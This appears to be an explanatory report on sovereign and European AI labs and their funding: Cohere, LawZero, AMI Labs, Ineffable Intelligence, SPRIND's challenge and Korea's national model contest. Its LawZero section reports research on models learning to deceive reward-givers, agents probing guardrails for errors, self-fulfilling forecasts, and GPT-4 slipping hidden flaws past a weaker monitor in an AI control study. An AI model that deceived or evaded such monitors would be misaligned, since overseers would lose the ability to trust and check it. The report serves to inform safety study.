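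A stake of 4.5% would rarely decide that vote, so the conditions attached to the money matter more. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) describes a commitment to stay Canadian. According to Dina, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. But it is also opening a headquarters in Berlin, so the value of the promise depends on where senior staff, research and intellectual property end up. Canada could already review a foreign takeover under its investment law, so the new conditions are more useful against a gradual move abroad, if a court can enforce them.

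### Public money in an American company's data centre

The share purchase is separate from an earlier subsidy. In December 2024 the government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, worth up to C$2 billion. It set aside up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. Cohere received the first award from the commercial part, worth up to C$240 million.

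Cohere is using the award to buy capacity in a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, run by the American company CoreWeave. At the prices assumed for Mistral's chips, $3 to $4 an hour, C$240 million would buy 43 to 57 million GPU-hours. That is eight to ten times what Mistral appears to have used for the main training run of Large 4. Cohere also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, but the award is large enough to matter to a company of its size.

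Critics object that Canada calls this computing "sovereign" when an American company controls it. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can compel American providers to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. The US government could also order CoreWeave to stop serving a customer, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

The government argued in 2024 that the award would let Cohere train its models in Canada and draw private capital into a new data centre there. Solomon, who became minister in 2025, has argued more generally that Canada can keep its sovereignty and build its own industry while working with foreign suppliers. Defenders can also point out that a Canadian operator would have had to buy American chips anyway.

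That last point is weaker than it sounds. An export ban would leave installed chips in place, but their operator could cut off a customer the same day. Canadian ownership of the data centre would have removed that risk. The award keeps the machines under Canadian as well as American law and keeps the work in Canada, which benefits privacy and employment. But it does little to protect Cohere in a dispute with Washington, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about sovereign AI.

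The subsidy also pays for a service, so Canada will own no machines once the money is spent. Cohere's promise to invest $1.2 billion by 2030 could correct this if Cohere buys and operates its own chips, but "computing infrastructure" may also cover long leases from companies like CoreWeave. The sum is close to the $1.14 billion the government is investing in shares, so taxpayers are in effect providing most of it. The $1.2 billion would pay for between a quarter and two-fifths of Woodward and Rogoyski's 100,000-chip cluster.

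That scale suits a company that sells compact models to banks, but not obviously Weinbach's stated ambition. He said yes when an interviewer on stage in Montreal asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### LawZero's money and governance

LawZero began inside Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Its name refers to the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to harm humanity. As a non-profit it has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it as Google bought DeepMind. This only partly protects its mission, since OpenAI also started as a non-profit and later built a very valuable company underneath it. LawZero's mission therefore also depends heavily on who sits on its board.

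In January 2026 LawZero named a board chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. The other members were Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The executive director is Sam Ramadori, who previously ran a company that used AI to manage buildings. His role leaves Bengio free to lead the science.

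LawZero started with about $30 million in donations and more than a dozen researchers. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Gates Foundation has also supported it. Most of these donors already funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. They are unlikely to press LawZero for a product, but the lab depends on a fairly small group of donors staying interested. Bengio expected the initial $30 million to cover about 18 months of research, until roughly December 2026.

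Canada's subsidy for Cohere's computing was nearly six times as large as that starting budget.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Companies build AI agents by training a language model to imitate human writing, then rewarding it for pleasing people or completing tasks. Imitation can pass on human motives such as self-preservation, and reward can teach a model to deceive whoever gives the reward. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, learns only to explain and predict.

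Its first part is a world model, which generates theories that could explain the observed data. The system uses Bayes' rule to give each theory a probability, favouring theories that are simple and make the data likely. It keeps many theories because those that fit past data equally well can make different predictions.

The second part answers questions. To estimate the probability that a statement is true, it asks how likely the statement is under each theory and takes an average, giving more weight to more probable theories:

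P(statement | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(statement | theory)

The system must treat text as evidence. If somebody writes on a web page that a drug is harmless, the system observes only that the claim was written. Whether the drug is harmless is a separate, hidden variable that the system must infer from all its other information, including why people write such things. An ordinary language model has no built-in separation between the claim and its truth, because its basic training only rewards it for predicting the next word.

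Nobody can list every theory about the world and add up the results, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation. One candidate method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio's group developed. A GFlowNet learns to produce many answers, each in proportion to its probability, whereas most optimisation looks for the single best answer. This should keep the system from becoming certain of one theory too early.

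The system's lack of goals is supposed to come from its training, which does not reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. It also keeps no plan from one question to the next. It may know a great deal about how to manipulate people, but nothing in its training should favour an answer because of the effects it would have.

LawZero's nearest practical use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail. When an ordinary AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold.

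Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Scientist AI assigns a 96% probability to the theory that the folder holds temporary files, in which case deletion has a 1% chance of doing harm. It assigns 4% to the theory that the folder holds the only backup, in which case the chance is 80%. The overall chance of harm is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 80%, or about 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion.

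*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more cautious rule, which judges an action by a plausible theory that predicts harm. If the guardrail counts every theory above 1% as plausible, it uses the 80% figure and blocks the deletion. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, such rules put an upper limit on the harm predicted by the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

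### What researchers have tested

The same paper tested its guardrails on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and some choices cause an explosion. The guardrails reduced the number of explosions, and stricter settings reduced the agent's reward more. A computer can do the Bayesian calculation almost exactly for a problem this small, so the experiment tests the logic of the guardrails, but not whether a neural network can approximate the calculation well enough for real decisions.

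*Search-Based Correction of Reasoning Chains for Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, including Bengio, tested another part of the idea on language models. A model that reasons in steps normally treats each earlier step as correct. The researchers attached a hidden true-or-false label to every step and searched for the set of labels that best fitted the final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the labels without the search. The method found errors reliably on logic puzzles and school mathematics, and it raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 25%.

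This is encouraging because it separates what a model wrote from what is true, which Scientist AI must do everywhere. But a wrong step in arithmetic is much easier to define than harm, and the model was not concealing its mistake.

### Objections

Many AI researchers doubt that a system without goals can compete. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that customers prefer systems that act for them, and that a system also learns faster if it can choose its own experiments and calculations. Companies have since sold agents on a large scale, which supports the commercial half of the argument. The guardrail is partly a response to this argument, since it lets companies keep their agents while adding a check. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system can recommend informative experiments by calculating which result would best distinguish between its theories, without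 pursuing any particular result.

People could also reintroduce goals through the way they use the system. A short program can query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action and repeat. The program and the predictor together form an agent, even if the predictor has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that people could misuse a Scientist AI in this way, so the design needs rules about who may query it and how. LawZero is therefore claiming only that its system would not turn against people by itself; someone could still use it to do harm.

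Predictions can also change what happens. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A predictor that learned to select self-fulfilling forecasts would influence events while appearing only to describe them. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, but it also makes some answers less useful, since people usually want to know what will happen after they act on the advice.

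The most serious technical doubt is whether a trained network can approximate the correct probabilities well enough. The proofs assume that the probabilities are correct and that the theories the system considers include the true one or an equivalent. A trained network will have errors, and a capable agent searching for a way past the guardrail will tend to find them. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training method should approach the correct probabilities as it gets more compute, so a bigger system would be safer. That would be an unusual and valuable property, but toy problems cannot establish it, because the errors that matter are those that remain in large networks.

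"Harm" also needs a definition. Scientist AI could treat the word's meaning as another uncertainty and block an action that is harmful under any plausible definition. Since almost every useful action harms somebody under some definition, a person still has to choose the threshold and decide whose definitions count.

### Whether a safety lab has to train the largest models

Anthropic's founders believed that safety researchers needed frontier models of their own, because some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable systems. Building those models meant taking on investors, customers and competitors. LawZero wants to avoid the pressures they bring, and it cannot afford to build frontier models anyway. One training run the size of Mistral Large 4's would use up more than half of its starting money, not counting salaries or the cost of repeating failed experiments.

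LawZero can do a lot without such a run. Bengio told the *Guardian* in June 2025 that it would start from open-source models, which already contain most of the knowledge a world model needs. An open model some months behind the leaders is probably good enough to test whether the method gives honest probabilities.

Bengio said in the same interview that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so using the method to protect people from the best agents would require a guardrail that at least matches them. Otherwise an agent may propose an action whose harm the guardrail cannot foresee.

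*AI Control* (2024), by Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, gives some reason to think this is too strict. They instructed GPT-4 to slip hidden flaws into its code and had the weaker GPT-3.5 monitor that code, with a small amount of checking by people. Their methods caught more sabotage than simpler ones, without losing most of GPT-4's usefulness. A weaker monitor can therefore help when the work is easy to inspect. It would help less with a plan that unfolds over months, whose dangerous consequences only a more capable system would see.

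Cohere can succeed with models well below the frontier as long as banks and ministries keep buying them. LawZero can prove its idea at a similar or smaller scale, but would then need a frontier-sized version, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, to guard a frontier agent. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the larger version. If an AI company pays, it will run the guardrail on its own agents and will probably want to set the threshold itself.

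## AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and the SPRIND teams: founding a lab around researchers

Yoshua Bengio started LawZero with a research idea and about $30 million in donations. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, raised more than 30 times as much from investors in March 2026. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), was less than three months old and had no product to sell. David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised slightly more than LeCun that spring for Ineffable Intelligence in London.

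Radical Ventures, a Toronto investment firm, calls such a company a "NeoLab": a startup founded by scientists from leading labs or universities to pursue a long-term technical breakthrough. Safe Superintelligence, an American NeoLab, reached a $32 billion valuation in less than a year without publishing a roadmap. Investors in these companies are paying for the founders and the colleagues they can attract.

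A well-known researcher leaves a large lab with a few colleagues. Their reputations bring in money to buy chips, and the chips attract researchers who would otherwise have stayed at a bigger lab. A high valuation also helps with hiring. AMI was worth about $4.5 billion after its first round, so an employee with a 0.1% stake would hold $4.5 million in shares on paper.

### AMI Labs and world models

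LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is AMI's executive chairman. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, previously ran the medical AI company Nabla and worked in LeCun's laboratory at Facebook. SBVA (2026), a South Korean investor in AMI, says the lab recruited from Meta and Google.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end. He wants to replace them with world models. At AMI, a world model is a neural network that predicts how a physical situation will change, including in response to an action, whereas LawZero uses the term for a set of theories about the world.

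The design LeCun favours is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor takes this summary and a proposed action, then predicts the summary of a later frame. Training reduces the error:

error = ‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(later)‖²

A model that predicted every pixel would waste computation on details such as moving leaves, which a JEPA can leave out of its summaries. But a JEPA's prediction error also falls to zero if the encoder gives every frame the same summary, so researchers have to add a rule that keeps the summaries different from one another.

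To plan, a robot encodes the scene in front of it and a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions inside the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Then it carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process. LeCun's team at Meta showed in 2025 that a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, could guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. The model had learned from more than a million hours of video but only 62 hours of robot recordings.

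Picking up a cup is far from the general intelligence that AMI advertises. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May strengthened the theory behind JEPA and showed that current models are still brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in October LeCun and Randall Balestriero said they had shown that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger. That is evidence that size alone does not produce good representations, but a customer can't tell from it whether the smaller model could do any of the larger one's work.

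AMI's *Official launch* (2026) puts the round at $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. The co-leads were Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Toyota's venture arm, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the French industrial group Dassault also took part. Sacra's *AMI Labs* also lists a Bpifrance fund as an investor, which would give the French public bank a holding in both AMI and Mistral.

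AMI's foreign investors do not yet control it. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts AMI's value before the round at $3.5 billion, so the round's investors together bought about 23% of the company. SBVA committed €30 million, enough for less than 1%. Founders, staff and any earlier investors kept the other 77%. If AMI sells a fifth of itself in each of three more rounds, their share will fall below 40%.

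Nvidia is likely to supply AMI's chips because it has invested in the company, but the investment doesn't determine whose data centres AMI uses. At least in its first years, AMI is more likely to be limited by a lack of good ideas than by a lack of computing. World models may need fewer chips than language models at first. V-JEPA 2 had about 1.2 billion parameters, while Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion. If AMI spent a third of its money on computing at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, it would get 86 to 114 million GPU-hours, roughly 16 to 21 times what the main training run of Large 4 appears to have used.

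AMI promises systems that are controllable and safe. LeCun is less worried than Bengio about what happens if that fails, and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). AMI will also need different tests from those that government institutes run on language models, because a system that moves robots may injure someone even if it has no capabilities related to malware.

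### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

Silver led the work at DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo at Go and the best chess programs at chess. Ineffable is betting that a general AI can learn in a similar way, from its own experience.

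The method is reinforcement learning, which Mistral also used to improve Large 4. A program usually tries to maximise the expected value of a sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program may therefore accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as a chess player does when sacrificing a piece.

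Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human text is limited and that a model that imitates it will struggle to go beyond what people already know. They say a program that acts can keep producing new data, which becomes harder as the program improves.

Success in Go is hard to repeat in fields such as medicine. A program can play millions of games of Go overnight and record exactly who won each one, but it cannot run millions of drug trials, and a good outcome for a patient is hard to reduce to a number. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, with users helping to decide which ones count. That would work best where a measurement is close to what people want. Elsewhere it faces Bengio's objection that rewards can teach a system to deceive.

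LeCun has long thought that trial and error is too slow a way to learn about the world, and once compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Europe's two largest research bets, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, therefore partly contradict each other. Europe benefits from having both because it is unclear which approach will work, but investors who have backed only one benefit less.

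SPRIND (2026) gives Ineffable's funding as $1.1 billion. According to press reports in April, two Californian firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed, led the round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The reports also listed Google and Nvidia as investors, so Google, Silver's former employer, has a financial interest in the lab he left to found. Both companies make AI chips and could supply the large amounts of computing power that simulated experience needs.

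### Britain's Sovereign AI Unit

According to the same reports, Ineffable has two British public investors: the state-owned British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI Unit. The government set up the unit after a 2025 plan recommended a body to increase Britain's stake in frontier AI. The plan also recommended that this body offer companies computing time, data and help with recruiting from abroad. James Wise, a venture capitalist, chairs the unit, which has up to £500 million.

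The unit's whole budget is smaller than Ineffable's first round. If it invested £25 million in each of 20 companies, each investment would buy well under 1% of a company valued like Ineffable. Britain would share in the profits if Silver succeeded, but a stake that small would not let it block a sale. The unit probably matters more to younger companies, for which £25 million and time on a public computer could be enough to run the first serious experiment.

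### SPRIND's ten teams

Germany chose to back researchers who could not raise a billion dollars on their reputations. SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on a competition called Next Frontier AI. Applicants came from more than 30 countries, and in July 2026 SPRIND announced ten teams: three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy.

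SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* names eight of the ten teams: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The other two are working in secret. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) says that several teams came out of universities such as Oxford and ETH Zurich, and that some founders had worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face.

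Each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in some important measure, such as how much data or energy a system needs. SPRIND ruled out plans that copied existing models or relied mainly on more computing. It reasons that European labs don't have the budgets to win a race on the current technology, so a newcomer's best chance comes when the technology changes. The teams' projects include systems that keep learning while in use and world models for robots. One team, presumably Weight Space Labs, is training a model on the weights of other neural networks.

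SPRIND funds the teams in stages, and a jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), the slides for a May webinar, gives the stage lengths and tests.

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team, before VAT | Length and end date | What a team should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | 7 months, to February 2027 | First technical evidence for its idea |
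| 2 | 6 | €8 million | 8 months, to October 2027 | Evidence on whether the idea scales; reliable engineering |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | 9 months, to July 2028 | A working prototype and long-term computing contracts |

The maximum amounts add up to €124.5 million, and a team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million. All ten teams were still working in late November 2026, according to SPRIND.

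The teams must also pay for computing out of the same money. At the prices assumed for Mistral, a team that spent its entire first €3 million on chips could run about 200 of them continuously for seven months. That is enough to test a new design on small models, but not to show that it still works on a large one, where many promising ideas in AI have failed. The jury will therefore have to eliminate four teams in February on rather limited evidence.

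Pim de Witte, a member of the jury, told SPRIND that researchers need to be free from paying for computing, raising money and meeting contractual milestones. The challenge partly frees teams from the first two, but it has milestones every seven to nine months, and a team that misses them loses its funding.

After the challenge, up to three winners are supposed to raise up to €1 billion each. According to an early version of the programme's website, this money is not part of the budget and nobody guarantees it. In SPRIND's *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table*, Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the programme and once worked at OpenAI, nevertheless says he wants investors' commitments in place by autumn 2028. SPRIND's winners will have to persuade investors with a prototype, whereas AMI had LeCun and raised nearly €1 billion before it had shown any results.

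### Why SPRIND takes no shares

The SPRIND money is legally "pre-commercial procurement", though people often call it a grant. In this arrangement, a public body buys research from several competitors and drops some of them after each phase. SPRIND's *Challenges for Tackling the Huge Trials of Our Time* gives the reasons for using it: contracts need little paperwork, teams can spend the money flexibly, and payment can follow within days of the jury's decision. Buying shares instead would have meant agreeing on a value for ten companies that barely existed.

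SPRIND (2026) lists shares and convertible loans among its other funding instruments, but it chose not to take equity in these labs, partly because of who would own them later. Founders who give up a fifth of their company for €3 million have less left to sell when they need €1 billion. Otterbach wants European shareholders to hold majorities in the labs, and says the programme leaves the teams in control.

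The agency gets something in return because EU state aid rules require it. According to SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026), teams own their results but must let SPRIND use them for its own purposes on request. If a team fails to bring its results to market, SPRIND can demand ownership of them without payment, or require the team to license them to others on fair terms. A team may sell its results unless the sale would conflict with public interests or security, and the buyer takes over the team's obligations.

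These terms protect the public better if a lab fails than if it succeeds. If one winner became worth €20 billion, a 5% stake would be worth €1 billion, eight times the cost of the whole challenge, but SPRIND will have no such stake. Germany would still gain taxes and jobs if the lab were German, but seven of the ten teams are from other countries.

There is no obvious way to secure the European majorities either. Teams must have their real headquarters in the EU, Britain, Israel or a member of the European Free Trade Association, such as Switzerland, but the rule doesn't restrict who may buy their shares. If private European investors don't provide most of the next €1 billion, American or Gulf funds probably will.

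### How many leading researchers could Europe hire?

Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, says in SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) that Europe produces excellent AI researchers but has failed to turn their work into leading companies. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or currently work in" countries outside the United States and China, a figure often used to support this kind of optimism about research talent.

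Everything depends on the "or". Someone from Lyon who has spent 30 years in California counts, and so does an American professor in Toronto. The only people left out are the 13 who both come from and work in the two leading countries. The 87 is the total for two overlapping groups:

87 = (from elsewhere) + (working elsewhere) − (both)

Suppose that 80 of the 100 come from countries other than the United States and China, 30 work in such countries, and 23 do both. Then 87 come from or work in those countries, but 57 of the 87 have jobs in the United States or China. If one in ten of those 57 were willing to move, a new lab could hope to hire five or six. The post's figure is equally consistent with 60 people working outside the two countries, or with ten, so it is very little help in estimating how many are available.

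LeCun's founding of AMI is exactly the kind of return that European governments hope for, but it leaves the total of 87 unchanged. He was born and trained in France, then spent most of his career in the United States. He would have counted among the 87 while he was Meta's chief scientist in New York, and he still counts now.

MacroPolo's tracker of AI talent separates where researchers come from and where they work. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in 2022, and uses the country of their first degree as a measure of origin. About 47% took that degree in China and 18% in the United States, leaving 35% from everywhere else. By workplace, 42% were in the United States and 28% in China, leaving 30% elsewhere. Even with no overlap, researchers who came from or worked in other countries would make up only 65% of the total. Citations build up over a career,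 so a list of the most-cited people leans towards an older generation, from before China trained so many researchers.

Citations are also a poor guide to whom a lab should hire. Training a large model takes people who can keep thousands of chips working together and find out why a run has gone wrong. Many of them publish little, because their employers keep this knowledge secret. Researchers from outside the United States and China also come from many different countries, so an Indian researcher in Seattle has no special reason to prefer Paris.

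The post claims only that an inspiring and well-funded project *could* attract many of these people. That is reasonable, and AMI and Ineffable are evidence for it on a small scale. But while some prominent researchers have signed a letter in favour of a jointly owned European lab, signing is a much smaller commitment than moving a family to work in one.

### Pay, visas and reasons to move

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, more than SPRIND is spending on ten teams. Such offers are rare, but they raise what other leading researchers can ask for. A full professor at a French university, by comparison, earns well under €100,000 a year.

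AMI and Ineffable can compete for at least some of these people. Paying a hundred researchers an average of $1 million each would use about a tenth of either company's first round every year, and shares could make up much of the difference with larger offers. A SPRIND team cannot do this. If it spent half of its first €3 million on staff, at a full cost of €200,000 each per year, it could employ about 13 people. Its recruits will mostly be researchers who want to work on the idea or who were going to stay in Europe anyway.

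A lab in Paris can employ any EU citizen without a visa, but since Brexit a lab in London has needed visas for most of its European recruits. A five-year Global Talent visa for Britain cost nearly £6,000 in 2025, and about the same again for each partner or child. A well-funded lab will pay this, so the cost mainly deters students and people considering a small startup. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas, which makes it harder for American companies to hire from abroad.

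The export order of June 2026, which also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, may have a stronger effect on people already in America. A researcher choosing between San Francisco and London now has to consider that there could be another such order.

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen since 2017, which is better evidence that researchers are staying away than that those who left are returning home. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries keep developing talent, but they list control over where it works among the things most states cannot achieve. Governments can change the conditions researchers would move to. According to the OECD post, university researchers often lack the computing power that companies use every day, even in countries with plenty of it. A government can fix that shortage more easily than it can match Meta's pay.

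### What happened to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind had no significant revenue, and its main asset was a small group of researchers in London, so the deal is a close precedent for a possible sale of AMI or Ineffable.

Britain kept many of the benefits of DeepMind, which stayed in London and hired many people there. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also trained people who later founded their own companies, including Silver and Mistral's Arthur Mensch. British investors probably would not have paid for all this. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 alone, and Google's parent company later wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

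When Google bought DeepMind, Britain lost control of the lab and most of its profits. Google decides which products use DeepMind's research and where the chips go. This has mattered more since June 2026, because an American order could cut British customers off from a model that researchers in London had helped to build. A foreign sale can preserve most of the benefit of a national lab if the aim is good jobs and a strong research community, but it removes most of the benefit if the aim is secure access to AI.

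Minority investors from abroad are a smaller danger, but they make a sale more likely. A venture fund normally has to return money to its own backers within about ten years, so it needs the company to go public or be sold. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* argues that Europe's most important AI companies have consistently gone to American buyers. Its examples are DeepMind, the Finnish company Silo AI, which the chip-maker AMD bought, and Aleph Alpha's link with Cohere, which doesn't fit because Cohere is Canadian. Some buyers are also European. The German software company SAP bought Prior Labs, whose models work on tables of data, in May 2026 and committed more than €1 billion to it, according to NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*.

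Governments have more power to intervene than they had in 2014. Since 2022 British ministers have been able to block the purchase of an AI company on national security grounds, and France also screens foreign investors. But these laws deal mainly with companies and their assets, and these labs depend mainly on their researchers, who can resign. Thinking Machines, an American NeoLab, lost several of its co-founders to Meta and OpenAI within a year of its launch. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and paid the company for a licence instead of buying it. Britain's competition authority decided that it could treat a mass hiring like this as a merger, and then cleared it, but it would have had no such power over researchers who left one at a time.

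## South Korea and India: governments that assign chips to chosen companies

South Korea and India assign chips directly to companies, whereas SPRIND gives its teams money and leaves them to find their own chips. Korea runs a contest in which the state rents Nvidia chips for a few teams, tests their models about every six months and drops the weakest. India backs a dozen developers at once and subsidises the price they pay for chips in private data centres.

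By December 2026, the Korean contest had eliminated the team whose model scored highest on an independent index. The government had also decided that the contest was too small to produce a model near the frontier and set aside about $3.5 billion for a second project.

### Five teams and a 95% target

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025. The ministry wanted a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Such a percentage depends heavily on the test, because a model can reach 95% of the leader's score in school mathematics but only half of it on long programming tasks.

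The foreign models also keep improving. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung says the ministry described the project from the start as a game with a moving target, so it adjusts the goals and tests at each stage (이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다*).

Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's main search engine; the telephone operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research, which belongs to the LG industrial group; NC AI, from the games company NCSoft; and the startup Upstage. Each group also included universities and other companies, some of which planned to use the finished model.

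The ministry offered chips, data and help with hiring. Each team was to start with about 500 advanced Nvidia chips and get more if it stayed in the programme. Naver and SK Telecom already rented out chips, so they used their own in the first stage, and the state rented chips for the other three. The ministry also put ₩10 billion (about $7 million) into training data for all the teams to share and gave each team about ₩2.8 billion to prepare its own. It offered to share the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad, but only Upstage asked for this.

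### The first cut

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' assessments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. LG came first in all three:

| Category | LG AI Research | Average of the five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Experts (35) | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| Users (25) | 25.0 | 20.8 |

Ten of the 40 benchmark points came from tests picked separately for each team. LG and Upstage both got all ten, so those tests did little to distinguish the strong teams.

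The plan had been to drop one team, but the ministry dropped two. NC AI scored too low to advance. Naver scored high enough, but the ministry disqualified its model because part of it came from China.

### What counts as built from scratch

The argument over foreign components had begun two weeks earlier, with an accusation against a different team. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had made its Solar Open model by altering GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.ai. He had compared some of the two models' weights using cosine similarity:

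similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are lists of corresponding weights. Identical lists give 1, and unrelated lists whose numbers average zero give about 0. Ko got about 0.97, but this was no evidence of copying, because he had compared normalisation weights. These rescale the signals passing between a model's layers and are usually all positive and close to one another. Even two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. Upstage showed its training records at a public meeting the next day, and Ko apologised.

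The case against Naver was much stronger. Its model read images with a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that a language model can process. Critics found that the encoder's weights were 99.5% similar to those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The correlation, which avoids the mistake in Ko's comparison by subtracting the average first, was 99%. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder, but said it had built the language model, the core of the system, itself. It said it had chosen a widely used encoder so that its model would work with other software.

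SK Telecom faced a milder complaint that some of its code resembled DeepSeek's. The company replied that it had trained its model from randomly initialised weights.

The ministry decided that teams may borrow published designs but not trained weights. Each team must initialise its own weights and train them itself. SK Telecom and Upstage met this condition, but Naver did not.

The rule does little to protect against foreign pressure, since Naver already had its own copy of the encoder. The better argument for the rule is that a team learns how to train an encoder only by doing it. However, the three teams that went through had submitted text-only models, so Naver left the contest because of a component that its competitors' models did not have.

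### An extra team and a second cut

With only three teams left, the ministry opened the contest to new applicants. Naver and NC AI chose not to reapply, and in February the open place went to Motif Technologies, a startup with a small research staff. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that critics objected to changing the rules mid-contest.

The ministry eliminated Motif in August. The second evaluation kept the 40, 35 and 25 point split (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The ministry initially withheld the totals but published them on 27 August, after Motif objected (이, 2026, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*).

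| Team | First-round model and licence | Second-round model | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters; Apache 2.0 | A.X K2, 688 billion | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open, 102 billion; own licence adapted from Apache 2.0 | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, 236 billion; own licence | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
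| Motif (eliminated) | Joined later | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

LG, which had won every category in January, came third and had the lowest index score. It said its decision to make its model much larger had slowed its progress, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026).

None of the three surviving models was close to the 95% target on this index. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, and Solar Open2, the best of the three, had 79% of Motif 3's score.

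The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China. In October, Downing said the best was Mistral Large 4, although its preview had scored nine points lower than Motif 3. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so neither model can be confidently ranked first.

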